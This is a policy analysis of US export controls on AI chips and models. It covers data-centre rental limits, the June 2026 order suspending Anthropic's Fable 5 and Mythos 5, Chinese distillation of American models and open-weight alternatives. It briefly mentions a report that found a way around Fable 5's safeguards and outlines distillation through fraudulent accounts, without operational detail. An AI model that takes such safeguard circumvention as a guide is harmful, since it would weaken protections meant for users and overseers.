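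BIS has set looser limits for other buyers. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company outside the embargoed group receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year as a low-risk amount, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s a year, while the new threshold allows 758 in total.

The threshold applies to data centres and apparently not to customers. An operator can't rent 700 H100s to each of five Chinese companies, since the rule appears to count all the chips together. But one Chinese company could perhaps rent 700 from each of ten unconnected operators. This would be a poor way to train a large model from scratch, because the sites would need fast connections, which might make them count as "linked". It would work much better for serving users or for generating trial answers in reinforcement learning,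 since small groups of chips can do those jobs independently.

### Licences for five more countries

Section 744.24 depends on what the seller knows. If a buyer lies convincingly about its tenants, the seller may ship without a licence and BIS may never hear of the sale. The rule therefore also requires a licence, whatever the seller knows, to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The government sees "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there. This requirement has no 12,000,000 TPP threshold, and it covers a Malaysian hospital as well as a cloud company with Chinese tenants.

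The licence requirement excludes buyers with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, subject to monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping its data centres in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. Section 744.24 still seems to apply to Microsoft if it rents more than the threshold to Chinese companies. The list of countries is based on the risk of diversion, regardless of whether a country is a democracy.

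The rule also restores older licence requirements for two further country groups, D:1 and D:4, whose members include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Stan reports that the rule also warns that the United States may respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or additions to the Entity List.

### Were the earlier rentals legal?

The government also makes claims in the rule about whether past deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access were legal. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable". They matter financially because a company that broke the export regulations can owe up to twice the value of the transaction.

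The operators can cite the opinions of 2009 and 2014, from which Wiley's lawyers conclude that US controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access before the new rule. The 90-day period also slightly supports the operators' case, because it would be odd to give companies three months to license something that was already illegal.

The government's best argument probably starts from the headquarters test. In guidance dated 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they still needed a licence for chips that are "for" companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, regardless of what had happened to the AI Diffusion Rule. A chip that ByteDance buys is clearly for ByteDance. BIS could argue that the same is true if a Malaysian operator signs up ByteDance as its only tenant and then orders chips to ByteDance's specification. The argument is much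 weaker for an operator with hundreds of customers, a few of them Chinese.

The May guidance left this question open. BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they could keep using the chips they already had until further notice, provided they otherwise complied with the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) points out that BIS did not define "bona fide operators".

### A rule that BIS issued but did not write

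In an unusual announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the National Security Council and the Treasury had ordered and written the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Days before the announcement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had described Commerce as completing the rule itself. Both accounts could be true if other departments took over a Commerce draft, but nobody has confirmed that.

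The background was a public quarrel over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing to Chinese firms and that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, but was back in the job by early December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), President Trump acknowledged the tension and suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied in a joint statement that Commerce had opened its investigation of Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to the company in June 2025.

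The quarrel could affect how BIS applies the rule. Its officials must now interpret the text and decide licence applications under it, while other departments claim the text as their own and the commerce secretary may have been reluctant to press China.

### How officials would enforce it

Customs officers can inspect a shipment of chips, but they cannot see a Chinese engineer log in to a server in Johor, so BIS has to rely on what exporters and operators find out about their customers and on the records they keep. A Chinese company could hide by renting through a Singapore firm with no visible Chinese parent. Section 744.24 covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company, which should include renting through such a middleman, but BIS would still have to discover the arrangement.

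BIS may not have the staff to enforce these limits. Gear Live notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found BIS stretched thin in policing physical exports alone. The article also cites Charles Mok, who argued in The Diplomat in July that broad restrictions could push legitimate customers in third countries away from American cloud companies and towards Chinese ones. That risk seems smaller under a rule based on the location of the customer's parent company than under one that required every foreign customer to prove it was legitimate. The risk is larger in the five listed countries, where local operators now have to wait for licences.

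### Data centres inside the United States, and the Remote Access Security Act

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags*, published two weeks after the rule took effect, that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Stan describes the new licence requirement as covering data centres "anywhere", but the two statements can be reconciled because section 744.24 applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip. Chips that Nvidia sells to a data centre in Virginia don't leave the country, and "transfer" in these regulations means a transfer within a foreign country, so the rule doesn't cover the sale.

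Oddly, this means a Chinese company could lose its 2,000 rented chips in Malaysia and lawfully rent 2,000 in Virginia, which would give it the same computing power. Washington gains some advantage from this, because American authorities can inspect a data centre in Virginia and order it to cut off a customer.

Officials and legislators have known about the domestic gap for some time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. In June 2026 Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in the House. The bill has the modest aim of creating a system for cloud companies to voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026).

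The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in 2025 by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would go further. It would give BIS power to regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled items through the internet or the cloud, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. BIS could then license the rental itself, without having to find a shipment or a change of use. That would give the limits on foreign data centres a firmer legal basis, and could extend them to American ones. The Act itself would not ban anything, since BIS would still have to write the rules.

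IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill because BIS's current authority over rented computing is unclear, but finds that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. The House passed its version in January 2026. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, lists the sponsors of the Senate bill, S. 3519, as Republicans David McCormick and Tom Cotton and Democrats Ron Wyden and Chris Coons. By early December the Senate had not passed it, and it was not among the three export-control bills the House had added to the annual defence bill.

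## The limits on access to AI models

A Chinese company with access to a leading American model would need far fewer chips, at least for training. The US government and American developers have therefore also tried to limit access to models. They can withhold a model's weights, block its use over the internet, or hold back answers that a rival could train on.

A developer can't take back a model's weights once someone else has a copy. Someone who uses the model online never receives the weights and loses access if the developer closes the account. But the user keeps the model's answers, and with enough of them can train another model to have some of the same skills.

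### The control on model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the full text of the AI Diffusion Rule, created a new classification, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private). Sending such weights to any country would have required a licence, with an exception for companies based in the United States or 18 close partners. The bureau also set security conditions for storing these weights abroad, because a thief could copy them and send them anywhere at once.

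The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. A cluster of 16,000 H100s running at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would take about six months to do that much arithmetic. For comparison, a common estimate of training compute counts six operations for each weight in use and each token of training text. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion weights per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so

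6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

or about a thirtieth of the threshold. V3 was nonetheless a strong model for its time, so a count of training operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

BIS exempted open weights, as it generally does with published material. A licence requirement would achieve little once anyone can download the weights. For similar reasons, BIS exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open model would have reduced the range of closed models subject to control.

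The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put no new restriction on using these models over the internet. It did see a risk in renting out computing power for training, since a foreign customer who trains a model on American servers ends up with the weights. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS therefore tells cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign when certain foreign customers want help training a model above the threshold.

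None of these limits took effect in practice, because the Trump administration abandoned the rule two days before companies had to comply. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule then removed the classification.

### The order of June 2026

The first control the government enforced on a model restricted its use. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations to use in defending computer systems.

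On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. With immediate effect, the company needed a licence before any export, reexport or transfer of either model to any foreign person in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A "foreign person" here includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the order covered a British engineer working at Anthropic in San Francisco as well as a ministry in Beijing.

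Anthropic could in theory have kept serving Americans, but it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) stress that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. They advise countries that depend on foreign models to keep open-weight ones as a hedge.

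The government and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was justified. It followed a report by researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both sides' accounts. In the government's account, given by David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, the flaw allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and the government acted only after Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it.

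Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the finding narrow and says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same software flaws, and every model tested could produce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the test is specific enough for others to repeat. The government has published no comparable evidence.

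On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained under the order. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access on 1 July.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government early access to future models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, prompt reports of serious flaws in their safeguards, and computing power for government testing.

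### Is answering a question an export?

The Commerce Department sent its order as an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but it had never sent one this broad.

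Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the regulations, allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers think the models' reported skill at hacking provides some factual basis for applying the second provision. But they know of no precedent for using it to require licences for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

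It is also unclear whether a model counts as "technology" under the regulations. The term means information required to develop, produce or use another item, and according to Mayer Brown the letter doesn't identify that item.

The most serious doubt is whether using a model counts as an export. The regulations treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If Anthropic gave a foreign employee a copy of the weights, this would probably qualify. But a customer sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology doesn't count as a release. The BIS opinions that had long kept cloud computing outside the regulations also suggest that using a model isn't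 an export.

One of the government's two possible replies is that the answers themselves are controlled technology, since instructions for a cyberattack might be "information necessary" to use hacking tools already on the control list. Rozenshtein finds this arguable for dangerous answers, but it would not easily justify blocking every answer, including help with a recipe. The government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which is the factual point in dispute.

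It could also argue that a foreign company can reproduce a model from enough of its answers, so giving access amounts to releasing the model. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, but the regulations still exclude the finished program from the rule on releases to foreigners. The analogy seems fair, but it is imperfect because training on a model's answers may be much cheaper than reverse-engineering a large program.

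Members of Congress raised some of the same doubts in a letter of 18 June, which asked the department to name every authority it was relying on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Five days later Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order struck down. Lutnick withdrew the order within a week of the suit, which probably left the court little to decide. BIS did not use the theory again in its November rule on rented chips.

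The legal case for export controls looks reasonable for weights, debatable for particular dangerous answers and weak for ordinary use of a model. The strength of the case has limited practical importance, because Anthropic complied with the order within hours. A company that ignored such an order would risk heavy penalties while it waited for a court to rule.

### A licensing system in practice?

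Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new models. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) argues that the result is still a licensing system in practice.

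Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, August 2026) argues at length that the administration now in effect licenses AI models. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave the government their names. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly completed its framework for future models but declined to publish it.

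A White House official denied that the White House approves releases by private companies, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews republished. But two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was deciding which companies could have the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

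Conner's description seems right about the incentives. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the government's request, but it had just seen Anthropic lose its two best models overnight. The word "licensing" fits less well in another way, because a normal licensing system has published criteria and some way to appeal. Conner, whose think tank is close to the Democrats, accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. He objects mainly to the secrecy, and wants Congress to require disclosure and court review.

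This system isn't aimed at China in particular. It delays new models for most Americans too, and Conner considers it an open question whether the system prevents developers from sharing models with other foreign governments.

### How companies exclude Chinese customers

American developers had restricted Chinese users' access to their models long before the government intervened. OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking software developers there from connecting to its models. These restrictions were company policy, not legal requirements. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, continued at the time to serve eligible Chinese customers from data centres outside mainland China.

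In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from places it doesn't serve, including China. The bar applies wherever the customer operates, so a Chinese group can't avoid it by signing up through a subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic said it did so because Chinese law can compel such companies to share data and cooperate with intelligence services. It also said they could use its models to help develop competing ones.

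These bars are easier to apply than the June order was. A developer can block a country's internet addresses and payment cards, and can ask a business customer who owns it. Checking the citizenship of millions of users is much more work. Determined customers can still get around the bars by hiding their location or ownership, and the developer finds out only if it investigates.

### Distillation

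Distillation usually works like this:

1. The developer collects a large set of questions, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. It sends them to the stronger model (the "teacher") and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning written out.
3. It discards bad answers, for instance by running the code or checking the final number.
4. It trains its own model (the "student") to predict each saved answer one token at a time, adjusting the weights whenever the prediction is off.

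The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, which gives the student a signal for reinforcement learning. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about distilling somebody else's model without permission, which OpenAI and Anthropic forbid in their terms.

An experiment by DeepSeek in January 2025 shows how effective the method can be for small models. DeepSeek used its R1 reasoning model to prepare about 800,000 examples, then used them to train an open model with 32 billion weights from Alibaba's Qwen series. The resulting model solved 72.6% of the problems in a hard American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, it solved 47%.

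OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, and repeated the accusation to a House committee in February 2026. Later that month, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 accounts that it considered fraudulent. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 13 million to MiniMax.

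If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens, all 16 million would come to 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the text on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is too little to replace the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge, but it could help a great deal with the later stages, which teach skills such as programming and using tools. Compared with the number of examples in the R1 experiment, MiniMax's alleged total is 16 times as large and DeepSeek's is less than a fifth as large. The figures count exchanges, so they don't measure how many of the answers were used in training or how much the resulting models improved.

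DeepSeek responded to OpenAI's earlier allegation when *Nature* published its R1 paper in September 2025, saying that it had not trained R1's reasoning on answers from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model, V3, contained some text that OpenAI's models had written, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly. This account is plausible because such text is now common on the web, but outsiders can't check it without the training data.

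American developers have responded mostly with technical measures. OpenAI shows users a summary of its models' reasoning and hides the full version, which would make better training material. In February Anthropic said it was building systems to recognise suspicious patterns of use, checking accounts more strictly and sharing what it found with other developers and cloud companies. It said it was also working on ways to make answers less useful for training a rival model without making them worse for ordinary customers. This is difficult because a clear explanation helps a model trained on it for much the same reasons that it helps a person.

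Suing would also be difficult. American copyright law generally does not protect machine-written text that has no human author, so a developer would have to rely mainly on its terms of service and enforce them against a company in China.

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and promised to share information about it with American companies. China's government rejected the accusation. Some US officials later suggested that they would retaliate with export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to Tech Policy Press, and the industry campaigned against the idea. Such restrictions would do little to stop distillation and would mainly affect American companies that use the Chinese models.

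### Models that anyone can download

All these limits apply to American models, and foreign users have alternatives. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. Several leading Chinese developers publish theirs. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and said it would publish the model's weights within two weeks. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and trails the best American models in tests of hacking skill.

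Such a model is available to anyone, but most people can't run it at home. Stored at half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up 1,400 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of 18 H100s. A medium-sized company or a university can rent that many, and customers with less money can pay a hosting company for each answer.

Chinese developers quickly used the June order in their marketing. The day after it, Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised access without borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) treats this as a response to the order. Z.ai can't have built the model in a day, but it could choose when to release it and how to advertise it.

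Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of use among its top models in 2026. OpenRouter lets software developers switch easily between models, so it attracts customers who compare prices. Its figures exclude people who use ChatGPT or buy directly from Anthropic, and the Chinese share of all AI use is surely much lower. The growth is still striking, and most of it came before the June order.

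In Anthropic's tests after the order, Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, found the same software flaws as Fable 5 and produced the same demonstration of an attack. For that narrow task, foreign users could therefore get from a Chinese company what the order withheld. Fable 5 was much stronger overall, so the order did withhold some capability on harder tasks. How much a control on American models can deny China depends on how far the best open model lags behind them. Chinese developers still need chips to close that gap and to serve the models they publish.

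## Theory: why denying compute should slow a rival, and why it might not

The argument for denying chips to China has four premises:

1. An AI model's capability depends on the compute behind it.
2. The leading chips come from a few suppliers that the United States and its allies can control.
3. A country cut off from those chips needs years to build substitutes.
4. The resulting delay is worth its cost.

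Someone can accept that controls would slow China and still oppose them, because the delay might be too short to matter or too expensive.

### Does capability depend on compute?

Developers have found that, other things being equal, training a model with more compute makes it better at a wide range of tasks. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a hypothetical example in which a $1 million model solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods and chips lower the cost of reaching each score over time, and in early 2025 Amodei guessed that it fell about fourfold a year. He thinks developers spend the savings on training smarter models instead of buying fewer chips, because smarter models are worth so much.

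In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) work out who gains from such savings. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so many more people could afford it. They call this the access effect. $1,000 also bought a better classifier in 2021 than in 2017, which they call the performance effect. A developer with a large budget benefits from the performance effect, so it still reaches new capabilities first, even as everyone else catches up with its old ones.

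If this is right, a chip shortage can delay China's access to a given capability but can't prevent it for good. Pilz and colleagues also say that the leader loses its advantage where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, because followers eventually get close enough that the difference doesn't matter.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, go much further. They argue that diminishing returns will leave even a company whose compute grows exponentially faster than its rivals' with little advantage in the end. One can see why from the usual formula for a language model's error in predicting text:

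error = E + A ÷ C^α

C is training compute, E is a floor that no model can get below, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.15, for example, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute has 10^0.15, or about 1.4, times the leader's error above the floor. If both developers scale up at the same rate, that ratio stays constant, but their errors above the floor shrink, and so does the absolute difference between them.

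The two papers conflict less than they seem to. A follower can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in error shrinks. The disagreement is over whether small differences in error matter, and *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) finds that the answer depends on the measure. Test scores can't exceed 100%, so they have to converge. The research group METR instead measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, in hours of human work, which has no ceiling. If that length doubled every four months, a model 11 months behind would manage tasks only about a seventh as long. Convergence therefore seems likely for jobs that a cheap model already does well, but unlikely for long, difficult work.

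### Few suppliers and slow substitutes

The premise about suppliers is the strongest of the four. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). Chips are also easier to control than ideas. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three reasons that recur in the literature: large clusters are detectable, sellers can withhold chips from particular buyers, and regulators can count operations. But Ansari warns that the period in which so few companies make advanced chips is ending.

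The controls also target an input China is short of. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that AI leadership requires energy, talent and compute, and that China meaningfully lags only in compute.

Two estimates suggest that Chinese substitutes for American chips would take years. David Feith, a former White House official, estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and thinks the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. That compares single chips, and China could partly compensate by making more of them if its factories could produce enough. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, models each country's total compute. In a scenario that combines strict American controls with an optimistic, rapid expansion of Chinese chipmaking, it projects that the United States will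 still have five times as much compute as China in 2030.

### A simple model of the lag

The following model turns a shortage of chips into a delay. It is an illustration, not a forecast.

"Effective compute" means physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. Suppose it grows g-fold a year at the frontier, and that a rival uses the same methods but has only 1/r of the compute. The rival reaches the leader's present level after L years, when g^L = r. So

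L = log r ÷ log g

For g, take 12. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling of the largest training runs every six months, which is fourfold a year. The remaining factor of three is an assumption about better methods. It lies between the 2.5 that they report for image recognition and Amodei's guess of four, which includes some gains from hardware. A rival with a tenth of the compute then trails by

log 10 ÷ log 12 ≈ 0.93 years

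or about 11 months. Growth of tenfold a year would make it 12 months, and 16-fold would make it 10, so the answer doesn't depend much on the exact rate. Working backwards, a lag of eight months would match a shortage of about fivefold.

The next table applies the formula to Rhodium Group's two scenarios. In the "transactional" one, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large US cloud companies. In the strict one, the government enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

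| Scenario | US compute as a multiple of China's | Lag in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional, 2027 | 7 | 9 months |
| Strict, 2027 | 12 | 12 months |
| Transactional, 2030, slow Chinese chip production | 5 | 8 months |
| Transactional, 2030, fast Chinese chip production | 3 | 5 months |
| Strict, 2030, slow Chinese chip production | 17 | 14 months |
| Strict, 2030, fast Chinese chip production | 5 | 8 months |

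*The multiples compare all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, not the sizes of individual training runs.*

The difference between the two policies in 2027 is only about three months. By 2030 it depends heavily on how fast Chinese factories expand. If strict controls don't affect that pace, they add three to six months to the lag. If they turn slow expansion into fast expansion, the lag is eight months under either policy, and the United States has given up the revenue without lengthening the lag. Much of the dispute between supporters and opponents of controls is about whether controls speed up this expansion.

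Controls also take time to work. Suppose two countries start level and one of them can't add any chips. Better methods still triple its effective compute each year, but the other country's grows 12-fold, so the restricted country falls about seven months further behind each year.

### What the model leaves out

**Copying.** A developer that obtains a rival's weights doesn't have to train the model itself. Others can also copy Chinese models. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing models it has already trained.

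**Distillation.** This gives part of the same benefit.

**Better methods.** A secret technique that halved the compute needed would give the developer that found it an advantage of about three months. To make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, Chinese developers would need methods ten times as efficient as the American ones, and would have to maintain that lead. This is hard for developers that publish their methods. Pilz and colleagues expect private discoveries to favour the companies with the most compute, since they also employ many of the best researchers.

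China could reduce its lag by concentrating its chips. Suppose the United States has ten times as many chips as China, but five American companies share them equally while China puts all of its chips into one project. That project has half as many chips as each American company, and its lag falls from 11 months to about three. In practice, China couldn't put all of its chips into one project without cutting off users of its AI services.

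**New kinds of training.** Amodei argues that when developers discover a new way to train models, everyone starts with small budgets, and raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million brings huge gains. A company with few chips can therefore keep up for a while. He thought reasoning models were at this stage in early 2025, and expected large budgets to regain their advantage as spending grew.

Most of these omitted factors shorten the lag, so one can't infer the size of the compute shortage from the lag alone. A country eight months behind might have a fifth of the leader's compute, or a twentieth of it and a lot of help from copying.

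### Where a shortage would show

A chip shortage may affect a developer's best model last. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, and Amodei cites reports, which he couldn't confirm, that the company had about 50,000 Hopper chips in all. If so, the main training run used about 4% of them. A company in that position could lose most of its chips and still train the same model if it ran fewer experiments and served fewer people.

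RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) emphasises these other uses. More chips let American companies run far more experiments than their competitors and offer new models to many users quickly. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the embargo on high-end chips the company's main constraint.

The number of AI agents each country can run may matter most. An agent is a model that carries out a long task on its own, and each running copy occupies chips. Even if a rival matched the best American model, with a tenth of the chips it could run only about a tenth as many agents. If the agents do AI research, the country with more of them should also find better methods faster, so the chip shortage would lengthen the rival's lag as well. This effect is absent from the simple model, in which both countries use the same methods.

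### What is a delay worth?

Amodei makes the most ambitious claim about what a delay could achieve. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. Because AI can help to build better AI, those countries might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He says the aim is to prevent Chinese military dominance, and that China should still share in AI's benefits to medicine and science.

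Amodei also wants to use the lead for safety. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he imagined being two years ahead of China and using six months of that to make AI systems safe. The lag model suggests that a two-year lead would be hard to get. At 12-fold growth a year, it would take a 144-fold advantage in compute, far more than the 17-fold advantage in Rhodium Group's strictest scenario. A lead of about a year looks more realistic, and six months of safety work would use up half of it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposes that developers slow down together, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

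Rhodium Group says the main uncertainty is whether AI that fully automates its own development would give the first country to reach it a decisive lead, or whether the effects would come gradually. If the lead would be decisive, getting there a few months earlier could be worth almost any sacrifice. If the effects would be gradual, China would get the same capabilities a few months later and little else would change.

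Critics doubt that a lead in AI would last. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He is arguing against dropping safety rules to stay ahead, but the point also applies to export controls. A small gap in scores can still mean a lead of many months, though, which weakens the point. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks the harder question of how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination, when factories, energy, logistics and alliances also decide wars. In his essays, Amodei writes much more about why the lead matters than about how a government would use it.

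### How denial could backfire

The economic objection is that controls create a protected market for Chinese chip designers. Designers need customers to pay for the next design, find faults in the current one and write software for it, and few customers would choose Huawei while they could buy Nvidia. If controls keep Nvidia out, Chinese designers get those customers without having to compete with it. *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors* (Castellano, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Chinese customers had expressed interest in more than six million Nvidia cards, worth nearly $70 billion at list prices. Castellano thinks Chinese companies could be shipping nearly ten million AI chips a year by 2030. Companies that large can also export their chips.

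The objection is strongest in the long run. For now, Chinese designers lack manufacturing capacity more than customers, and extra orders don't quickly improve the chips a factory can make. Beijing also protects its market whatever Washington does. Matt Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser, told a House committee that in December 2025, the month Trump announced the H200 sales, China had set aside nearly $70 billion in chip subsidies. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* concludes that China has the motive to catch up with or without controls.

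A related theory is that scarcity makes engineers more efficient. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that Chinese companies are learning to make progress without constantly adding hardware. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) adds that shortages and doubts about access to American models may have increased the value of models that people can run and adapt themselves. Amodei replies that every leading developer looks for efficiency gains, and that DeepSeek had too many chips for the controls to be the main cause of its innovations. Gregory Allen of CSIS sees some merit in the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency shows the controls are failing to restrain China, but rejects the further claim that strong AI doesn't need huge numbers of chips. A developer that learns to do more with each chip also gains more from having extra ones.

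The threat of cutting off supply can give a supplier leverage over a customer for years, but carrying it out teaches the customer never to depend on that supplier again. Reality Is Malleable's *The Chip Door China May Not Walk Through*, an anonymous essay, argues that Washington can approve access to chips but can't easily restore trust in that access. American officials have been open about the threat. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison with Cold War controls, recalls that Jake Sullivan, as national security adviser, called export controls "a new strategic asset" for imposing costs on adversaries. Supporters of denial can answer that leverage is worth nothing if nobody ever uses it, and that the time to use it is before AI becomes decisive.

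The most serious objection is that denying compute could make war more likely. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming advantage. A government that believed Amodei's account of a lasting lead would have strong reasons to sabotage American data centres, restrict its own exports or use force before the lead became permanent. China would also lose less from a war that destroyed Taiwan's chip factories if it had already lost access to their chips. These dangers grow as the lead becomes more decisive, so an argument that counts the full benefit of a decisive lead must count them too. But a China with equal AI might also be more willing to fight, which is one of Amodei's reasons for wanting controls. Theory alone doesn't show which risk is larger.

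### Sell, to keep China dependent, or deny, to keep the lead

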